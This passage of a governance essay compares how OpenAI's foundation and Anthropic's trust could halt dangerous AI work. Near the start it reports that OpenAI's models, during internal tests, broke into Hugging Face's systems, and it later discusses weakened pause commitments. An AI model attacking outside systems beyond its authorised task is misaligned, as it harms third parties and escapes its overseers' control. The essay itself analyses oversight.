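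OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. But according to Not For Private Gain, the company took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Not For Private Gain argues that the incident casts doubt on whether the company follows the mission-only duty. This inference seems weak, because the duty binds directors, while the people who let the test continue were apparently staff, who may have misjudged the danger without thinking about investors. The incident is better evidence of a different weakness, that a board can't act on warnings it doesn't receive.

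OpenAI has disclosed only what its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) did after the incident. The committee oversaw the company's review, and managers briefed it regularly on new security controls, which OpenAI said it had adopted "at the cost of research velocity". The company has not said whether the committee knew of the warnings in May and June or had approved the tests.

The committee's best-known power, its authority over releases, would have been little help. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already known to the public, and the more capable one was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so no release decision would have led the committee to review it. The committee could have prevented the break-in only by intervening in internal testing, where its authority is less clear.

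Harm during testing also weakens the comparison with foundation-owned firms. A brewery or a drug company mostly endangers outsiders through what it sells, so an owner who can stop sales can stop most of the danger. An AI developer, however, can harm another company before selling anything.

### The slowdown in August and the release of Astra

OpenAI slowed its work after the incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses this policy to decide whether a model is safe to develop and release.

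According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had paused two weeks of the training that prepares models for release and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It had also suspended much of its research on Astra and on hacking until this work could meet a stricter security standard. Heath (2026) added in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources to safety.

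OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause, and launched Astra on 3 September. In late September it delayed a new model because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026).

These decisions are the best evidence that OpenAI will accept some commercial cost for safety. The stop-and-assist clause did not require them, since they did not depend on a rival being ahead, and OpenAI did not wait for its competitors to slow down too. Sam Altman mentioned this record at the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, saying that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do it again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also said that companies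 should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control.

It is much less clear whether the foundation's powers contributed to the slowdown. OpenAI announced it as a company decision, and there is no public account of the SSC ordering it. A company without a foundation might have done the same after such an embarrassing break-in, especially with regulators watching. Carlsberg's exit from Russia is hard to attribute to its foundation for the same reason.

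Not For Private Gain also criticises the order of events. OpenAI had promised to add safeguards for Critical models to its framework before any model reached that level. But it had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it had no such safeguards in place when Astra approached the threshold. OpenAI acknowledged the gap in August and promised to revise the framework. The campaigners gave it credit for this, but thought that a safety policy should come before an incident. That seems right, because a board can't easily hold managers to a standard they haven't yet written.

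On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the research organisations Apollo Research, METR and Transluce and the company Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside OpenAI. These outsiders may notice the kind of warning that OpenAI's staff missed in May, though OpenAI or the SSC would still have to act on it.

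### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven board members are also directors of the company. Kolter was the only exception until the foundation announced on 9 September that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had joined its board. The memorandum had given OpenAI until late October to find a second director who would serve only the foundation.

A coalition of critics published the *OpenAI Report Card* a year after the settlement. It concludes that OpenAI's boards met the minimum requirements but not the intent behind them, and it describes Christiano's appointment as a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The timing suggests that the uproar played a part, but an appointment can be convenient for the company and still put a well-qualified person in a useful position.

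Only two of the foundation's eleven directors don't also sit on the company's board. To dismiss that board for being reckless, they would need the votes of at least four of the nine shared directors, who would be voting to remove themselves or colleagues with whom they had made the company's decisions. At Novo Nordisk the foundation and the company share a chair, but most of the foundation's other directors have no seat on the company's board. OpenAI's shared directors must take a yearly course on their duties to each body, taught by the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers.

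The memorandum also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company easily complies if independence only means not being an employee. The critics use a broader definition that takes business ties into account. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are important OpenAI customers. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. According to the report card, Altman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the settlement.

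OpenAI can answer that the memorandum lets the company's board decide which relationships compromise a director's judgement. That is a fair reading, but it leaves the directors to judge their own independence. Customers and suppliers also have their own reasons to dislike a halt, which could interrupt a service customers rely on or reduce what OpenAI buys from suppliers.

The report card goes too far in concluding that a year of OpenAI's behaviour proves the company would never put its mission before profit. The coalition cites conflicts of interest, the closure of four safety teams over about two years and the Hugging Face incident. These are serious charges, but the August slowdown and Kolter's two delays count against that conclusion.

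### Staff, reports and investigations

The SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence in September that the foundation had any staff to help it supervise the company. The foundation had no chief executive either, though it had hired people to make grants. The company must provide the staff, research and technology the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. The foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree, so if the committee lacks help, the foundation has apparently not insisted on it.

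OpenAI must also publish a report at least once a year showing progress towards its mission. None had appeared by September, and there has been no sign of one since, although the first anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October. The memorandum doesn't give a date for the first report, so OpenAI may argue that it isn't late. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain when the SSC has used its powers, what it knew before the Hugging Face incident and how OpenAI would carry out the stop-and-assist clause.

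The attorneys general can learn more than the public. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the foundation's board members twice a year, but neither side has published anything about these meetings. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, his office is also investigating the Hugging Face incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety from OpenAI and Anthropic.

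Before the break-in, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI's treatment of users, their data and children, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Because consumers can complain about such harms, officials can find them more easily than a danger that has so far appeared only in internal tests.

### What the foundation would lose by stopping

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit had about $14 million. By the end of the year its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity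 and Share Rights* (2026) puts the nonprofit's 2025 grants at about $41 million. It has since made $1 billion in commitments over eight months, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth therefore depends on one company. The Hershey trustees thought 57 per cent was too much to have in one company, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation has large investments outside its drug company. If the OpenAI Foundation closed OpenAI for good, it would lose almost everything it could give away. Even a delay that lowered the value of its equity by 5 per cent would cost it $7 billion, or about 170 times its grants in 2025.

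The restructuring also gives the foundation additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which may add to the pressure. The foundation's original 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company, so a tenfold rise would correspond to about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed and could bias the SSC. The effect on a pause of a few weeks should be small, because a few weeks is a short part of a 15-year period. It would be much larger if the directors were considering a halt of several years, or if the price were just below the target as the deadline approached.

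Legally, these losses should not affect a decision about safety. The foundation is a stockholder, so the ban on considering stockholders' financial interests also covers its own stake. A spokesperson for the foundation said that its holding would support its mission. That is probably sincere, but a director could use the same reasoning to bring the losses back into a safety decision, arguing that $7 billion could pay for a great deal of medical research or AI safety work and that giving it up would therefore harm the mission.

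Such an argument can be right. A delay that cost $7 billion in grants would be a poor use of charitable money if it removed only a trivial risk, but it would be worthwhile if it removed a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion of damage. But the directors have to estimate the probability of a disaster, whereas they can look up the value of the shares, and nine of them also answer for the company's results.

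A stock market listing would make the cost of caution more visible, because every announcement of a delay could move OpenAI's share price within minutes. OpenAI took the first formal step towards a listing in June, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The company is already under commercial pressure. EconoTimes reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier.

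But a listing could reduce the foundation's conflict of interest by making it easier for the foundation to sell ordinary shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere. It would then have less to lose from a halt, and it would keep the right to appoint the company's directors as long as it kept its Class N shares. Judge Morgan had raised a similar possibility for the Hershey trustees.

Selling shares would weaken the foundation in one way, by making it easier for investors to dismiss a cautious director. If the foundation reduced its ordinary shares from 26 to 10 per cent of the total, those investors would need about three-quarters of the shares it did not own, instead of nine-tenths.

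## How Anthropic's trust and founders share control of a listed company

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put its own proceeds from the sale at about $91.6 billion. The buyers got very little control, because Anthropic's seven co-founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, have a majority of the general votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors.

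Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, states the company's public benefit purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance such a purpose against other interests, and the word "responsible" leaves room for a pause. But Anthropic's purpose does not say that other developers could fulfil it, as OpenAI's 2018 Charter did of its mission. A director could reasonably argue that closing the company for good would not serve the purpose, because the company would no longer be developing or maintaining AI.

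### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only two of them give their holders a financial stake in the company.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, at most 49.9 per cent of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
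| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company called the Founder LLC. Its seven members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board; and five other co-founders. A majority decides how to vote the share, so any four members can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

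If the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Three founders could therefore keep it in existence, and two of them would apparently be enough to direct half the company's general votes.

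The founders can keep this power while owning very little of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into a charitable fund and described them as about 5 per cent of the company. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which the seven founders held about a tenth. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98 per cent of these shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. If all seven did so, they would control 50.1 per cent of the votes with about 0.2 per cent of the capital. The Carlsberg Foundation, by comparison, needs about 16 per cent of the capital to hold the votes its charter requires.

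Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, but a gift of shares doesn't always transfer the votes. The contracts filed with the prospectus include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

The large technology companies that supply Anthropic have invested in it but hold few votes. Seven of them, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, bought $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. Microsoft had no votes on OpenAI's board in November 2023 either, but it helped bring Sam Altman back because it could offer jobs and computers. Anthropic's partners have similar influence. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue.

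### Four seats out of seven

Anthropic has planned some version of the LTBT since 2021. When it announced the trust in 2023, it explained that it expected AI to harm and benefit outsiders more than any earlier technology had, and thought ordinary corporate law gave directors too little reason to consider these effects.

The trust could at first elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four. The founders fill the other three through their Class F share, which has more voting power than all the Class A shares combined. At the listing, two of those three seats were to go to Dario and Daniela Amodei, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic leaders to control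 AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* in The Jerusalem Post.

The trust has had trouble using its majority. It filled its fourth seat in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, but Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, then, the trust's directors could not outvote the others if Amodei opposed them.

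The trust, which has five seats, has also been short of trustees. In August Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left his seat to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. If trustees can expect senior jobs at the company they oversee, they have a financial interest in staying on good terms with it, even though they own no shares. Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was too lenient as a trustee.

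Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. One of them was Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The four serving at the time of the October filing were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, though none of these four became known for work in that field.

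Because the trust, a single shareholder, elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL, that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, both got their seats through the trust.

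### What the trustees hear and what they cannot order

The Class T share entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. loops gives two examples from the certificate of incorporation, a transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and a transfer of a majority of the shares. Both would give someone else control of the technology. Neither example covers a decision to train a more dangerous model or release one to the public.

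*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article published in German by Bilanz, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. That seems true only indirectly. The trust's right to notice is not a veto, and according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus. They can advise the company's leaders, and they can elect and remove directors.

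If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they considered dangerous, they would first try to persuade the chief executive and the board. If that failed, they would have to remove the directors who supported the release, find replacements, and wait for at least four of the seven directors to vote against it. A company can release a model in an afternoon, so the release could happen before they finished. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needed 24 days to replace a board after announcing its plan, even though it already had most of its candidates. The trustees might act faster because they don't need a shareholders' meeting at which other investors vote, but they had left one seat empty for months.

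The trustees' own instructions are also less strict than the rule for OpenAI's directors, who must consider only the mission when they decide safety matters. The trust has the same purpose as the company, and it must use its powers to ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" the interests of stockholders, the public and the people the company affects. A trustee who weighed investors' losses when deciding whether to oppose a release would be following these instructions.

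### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) an experiment and set "failsafe" rules that let stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. The required majority increased as the trust gained power.

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) describes two ways to change the trust. Until November 2025, the first required 75 per cent of the voting power, not counting the trust's own shares and certain non-voting stock, and the second required majorities of the founders' shares and of the preferred stock that investors held. After that date, the first required 85 per cent, and the second required the support of 75 per cent of the founders' voting common stock. The site uses an AI model to check its entries against the certificate, so these figures deserve some caution. If they are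 right, the change let any group with more than 15 per cent of the votes block the first route, where it had previously needed more than 25 per cent.

Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026, and loops found no clause in the new version that let other shareholders override the trust. Those shareholders could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with the prospectus three weeks later.

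Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust in the listed company if the employees join them. The employees vote through their Class E stock, which exists only to give them a say on a few such protections. They lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor.

Public investors have no comparable power, because they hold at most 49.9 per cent of the general votes and cannot form any majority without the founders. This protects the trust from investors who might buy shares to remove a cautious board, which would have been a real danger once anyone could buy them. But it also lets the founders overrule the trustees, who are meant to check the founders' decisions.

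The same kind of coalition defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, although OpenAI's staff had no formal power and had to threaten to leave. At Anthropic, the founders and staff could vote instead. If the trustees' directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety dispute, he would need the support of three other founders and enough employees.

Requiring the employees' support is a better safeguard than letting the founders act alone, because the employees might refuse. Many joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and a vote of their own lets them side with the trustees against the founders. But they also own stock in the company, and in a dispute they would probably know the founders much better than they know the trustees.

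Anthropic designed the trust so that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. A member of the public who thinks the trustees have neglected safety has no equivalent right.

### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Anthropic's clearest commitment to stop training was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter safeguards against misuse. If its models' capabilities grew faster than Anthropic could meet the next level's requirements, the company would pause training until the safeguards were ready.

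Suppose tests showed that a model in training could soon give a terrorist substantial help in making a biological weapon. Anthropic would have to protect the model against theft and show that users could not easily get such help from it. If it could not do this in time, the policy required a delay, regardless of the model's expected earnings or what other companies were doing.

The first version already allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A 2024 revision also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk.

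In February 2026 Anthropic made the pause conditional, saying it would delay development only if it was leading the AI race and its leaders thought there was a significant risk of catastrophe. It also separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. In return it promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, some with outside review.

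Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued. Anthropic also argued that tests of dangerous abilities had been less conclusive than it had hoped in 2023. A test might neither rule out a danger nor confirm it, which made a fixed threshold hard to apply. Governments had been slower to regulate AI than Anthropic expected, and it thought a private company could not reach the highest levels of security without their help.

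Chris Painter of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, told the magazine that he understood the change but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger might grow gradually with no single moment of clear warning. Other critics objected that Anthropic had used the original promise to present itself as the careful developer, then dropped it when it became hard to keep.

Painter's objection seems the more important one. Anthropic's reasons may all be good, but the revision leaves the decision to delay with executives, who must judge that they are ahead, that the risk is significant, and that a delay would reduce it. A company under commercial pressure can find grounds to doubt any of these. The revision also showed that the earlier promise was weak, because the policy's rules let the board change it after consulting the LTBT, without the trustees' agreement.

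The new condition is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, which applies only when a rival is ahead. If Anthropic were leading, close to AGI and worried about a catastrophe, it should delay, and OpenAI should stop competing and help. Neither promise would require anyone to stop if OpenAI were leading.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that its governance might lead it to sacrifice profit, even over the long term, and that this could reduce the value of its Class A shares, according to The Jerusalem Post. An investor who later lost money because of a pause would find it hard to claim they had not been warned.

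The company was more guarded about when it would slow down. According to Mowshowitz, it told investors that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that other measures to pace the most advanced AI would have to apply across the industry. He thinks the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is a sales document that lawyers write to avoid lawsuits, so its tone is poor evidence of what the founders would do in an emergency. Its account of the business plan is more informative. Anthropic told investors that it plans to "close the loop", meaning that its AI would do the research that produces better AI. It said it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

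Anthropic's safety policy treats the same development as a danger and sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting a large enough speed-up. On 5 November METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying publication could speed up other developers.

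Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it had decided this "based on what we expect from future models", not on what current models had done.

This counts somewhat in the company's favour. It could have waited for stronger evidence, but it reported the threshold to investors days before asking them for money. However, METR had found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, so the company may have had little choice. The announcement did not delay the listing, which went ahead nine days later.

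On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. It also said that it may slow down or hold back, but set no condition for doing so.

A pause would now cost the founders, who would have to order it, a lot of money. At the offering price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. If news of a pause lowered the price by 5 per cent, each founder would lose about $1 billion on paper, or $200 million on the fifth that they have not pledged to give away. The best reason to have trustees is that they would lose nothing.

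The company's contracts add to the pressure. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, while it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. Broadcom, a chip maker, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of rent for chips, with interest of at least 9 per cent a year. If Anthropic used the full amount, the interest would come to about $3.8 billion a year and would keep accumulating through a pause.

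### Whether choosing directors is enough

Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Much of the evidence supports him. The trustees can't halt a release, and the founders and employees can overrule them. The current trustees have mostly worked outside AI safety, and the trustees were slow to fill a seat that would have given their directors a majority.

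Anthropic's answer is that the trust can affect decisions without making them. Directors who owe their seats to the trustees will consider what the trustees would think, much as directors of an ordinary company consider its shareholders. Anthropic expected the board to make the important decisions about AI, and the trust to ensure that directors had reason to weigh the public's interests. A board can dismiss the chief executive, reject a budget or stop a product, and whoever chooses most of its members has some influence over these decisions. The Novo Nordisk Foundation changed the direction of a company much older than Anthropic by choosing directors.

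The limited release of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, gives this view some support. In April 2026 the company offered Mythos only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Those organisations could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. The trustees reportedly influenced this decision, although the Class T share gave them no authority over it. Kahn (2026) similarly writes in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks.

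But the Mythos release doesn't show what happens when the trustees and the founders disagree. Anthropic's managers already had reasons to be careful with a model that could break into their customers' computers, and the limited release also brought them goodwill from large companies, so advice to be careful was easy to follow.

The trustees' power to choose directors is probably enough to deal with a slow problem. If Anthropic's leaders neglected safety for a year, the trustees would have time to notice, warn them and replace the directors who tolerated it. A sudden problem would be harder, because the trustees might not hear about it until after the board had decided. They could reduce this weakness without changing the certificate by keeping all four seats filled and choosing directors with the knowledge and temperament to stop a release on their own.

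OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly, but it belongs to a foundation whose directors nearly all also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are separate from the board they elect, but they cannot halt anything. Neither company has given anyone independent of its management and board the power to stop a release.

The public can at least see a little of what the trustees think, because they wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's first *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is required to publish a similar report but has not yet done so. Criticising the company in a commentary would be an easy way for the trustees to use their independence, since they would not need four votes on the board to publish it.

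The trustees' formal position should strengthen over time. Mowshowitz expects the LTBT to run Anthropic once enough founders have left and the Class F share is gone. The public's Class A shares would then decide the three seats that the founders now control, and directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so investors would need longer to replace them. But three founders are enough to postpone this for decades, while Anthropic already expects its next models to speed up AI research enough to meet the company's own danger threshold.

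## Does preventing catastrophe require the company to survive?

A mission to prevent catastrophe could in principle require a board to close the company. The leaders of AI companies usually argue instead that a careful developer can reduce the danger only while it is near the front of the field, so it must survive, raise money and keep up with its rivals. If they are right, a board following such a mission must do much the same as a foundation whose charter requires it to keep its company alive.

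OpenAI made a brief version of this argument in its 2018 Charter, which said the company had to be at the cutting edge. Anthropic's chief executive makes a fuller one in his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that a company that builds AI carefully can lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist" (Amodei, 2026).

### What the argument assumes

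The argument assumes that other companies would build powerful AI anyway, and that the careful company is safer than whoever would take its place. It also assumes that the company must be at or near the front for its care to matter, and that its presence does not speed up the race so much that the added danger cancels out the benefit.

Anthropic relied on the first of these in February 2026, when it made its promise to pause conditional. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), Anthropic wrote that one developer pausing while less careful ones continued "could result in a world that is less safe".

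Amodei supports the third assumption with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies push their rivals to copy them. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He believes this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. If so, a company could slow down, lose its lead and keep some of its influence. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", which puts the fourth assumption in doubt.

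### An invented example

Suppose one developer will reach the most powerful form of AI first, and the risk of disaster depends on which one it is. A careful company has a 30 per cent chance of being first, and a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it is. Its rivals have a 70 per cent chance of being first, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if one of them is. If the company stays in the race, the risk is 0.3 × 5 per cent plus 0.7 × 10 per cent, or 8.5 per cent. If it leaves, a rival is certain to be first and the risk is 10 per cent, so a board that cared only about the public would keep the company going.

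Now suppose the company's presence speeds up the race, which leaves everyone less time for safety and adds two percentage points to every developer's risk. The risk if the company stays is then 0.3 × 7 per cent plus 0.7 × 12 per cent, or 10.5 per cent, and the public would be safer if the company closed.

Staying is the better choice whenever

chance of leading × (rivals' risk − own risk) > risk added by a faster race

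In the example the left side is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 points, so the company should leave if it adds more than that.

Amodei's Race to the Top could make staying the better choice again. If the company's example led its rivals to adopt safeguards that cut their risk by two points, the total risk if it stayed would be 9.1 per cent, even with the faster race. Without those safeguards, the company could still stay but slow down. If that left it with a 20 per cent chance of leading but added only half a point to everyone's risk, the total would be 9.5 per cent, which is better than either racing or leaving. The argument for survival therefore doesn't justify everything a company does to stay ahead.

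### Why a board would judge this badly

The two facts that matter most are how much safer the company is than its rivals and how much its presence speeds them up. Both are hard for its directors to judge. They see their own company's safety work every month and know little about their rivals', so they can easily conclude that the rivals do less. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, each leading developer might believe it is the most careful and so decide to continue. They can't all be right, and if they are equally careful, the left side of the inequality is zero and any company that speeds up the race makes the public less safe.

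The effect on the race is even harder to measure. In *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a writer on the forum LessWrong guesses that Anthropic's presence speeds things up "at least a little", because competition pushes companies to release products with less care. Nobody has a good way to check this guess. But in the example, even a small effect would change the answer if it came to more than 1.5 points.

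Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. His estimate covers the whole industry. To decide whether Anthropic should exist, a director would also need to estimate the risk without Anthropic, and would have to trust the difference between two very uncertain numbers.

Directors could reasonably argue that when they are unsure they should stay in the race, because a company can leave later but can't easily return. However, they could make the same argument every year, and most of the people who advise them would lose money and their jobs if the company left.

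The Carlsberg Foundation has a duty to protect its brewery whether or not other brewers are worse. An AI company with a mission to prevent catastrophe is different because its survival is a means to that end, and the board has to keep checking that it still serves that end. Amodei accepts this in principle, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though that promise depends on what its leaders are willing to believe.

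### The pull of capital and talent

Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, doubts that a company's governance can keep this kind of judgement honest for long. Drawing on OpenAI's board crisis, he argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that a company serious about a social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives" (quoted in Board Agenda, 2023). He expected even an inventive structure to struggle against the profit motive, a problem that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift".

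An AI company needs enormous computing power and a few hundred unusually skilled people to train a leading model. Investors can refuse to fund the next model, and the researchers, who usually own stock, can leave for a competitor. Either group can therefore make a halt damaging to the company, even without a seat on the board.

The sums are much larger than in 2023. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private sale alongside it. Even with the cash it already had, that is less than a third of what Mowshowitz estimates it has committed to spend on computing power. The rest must come from customers or new investors, and a long pause could drive both away.

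Those investors also include Anthropic's suppliers. Broadcom, which already supplied it with chips and credit, bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Google paid about $10 billion for shares and may lend or invest another $10 billion if Anthropic meets certain conditions. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) calls such financing circular because much of the money returns to the companies that provided it. If Anthropic stopped training models, Broadcom could lose rent, interest and the value of its shares all at once.

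Even Anthropic's charitable giving depends on the company's growth. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic announced that its board could give its charitable fund another 2 per cent of the shares, on top of an initial 5 per cent, for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value rose by 50 per cent and the board made the addition, the fund's stake would grow from 5 to 7 per cent and be worth 2.1 times as much. A director who wanted to help workers displaced by AI, one of the causes Anthropic mentions, would therefore have a charitable reason to prefer growth.

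The share price would reflect the cost of a pause, but not most of the cost of a disaster. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophe could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry.

### Replies to Tallarita

By contrast, the Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) object in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI and Anthropic take billions from profit-seeking investors and then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to give up. Their title refers to the ice-cream maker whose independent board repeatedly fought its owner, Unilever, over political causes. They think this danger explains Anthropic's pre-listing failsafe rules, which they call a "kill switch" for investors.

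The evidence so far favours Tallarita. OpenAI has abolished the cap on investors' profits and Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause, while neither board is known to have imposed a large loss on investors against management's wishes. The kill switch also illustrates the pull he describes, because a company that has to raise capital may need to reassure investors with a way out of the mission.

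Public benefit corporation law offers some protection. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's high offer for the company in 2022, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Public benefit corporations exist partly to avoid that situation. But the law protects directors who want to refuse money, and Tallarita worries that directors will stop wanting to refuse it.

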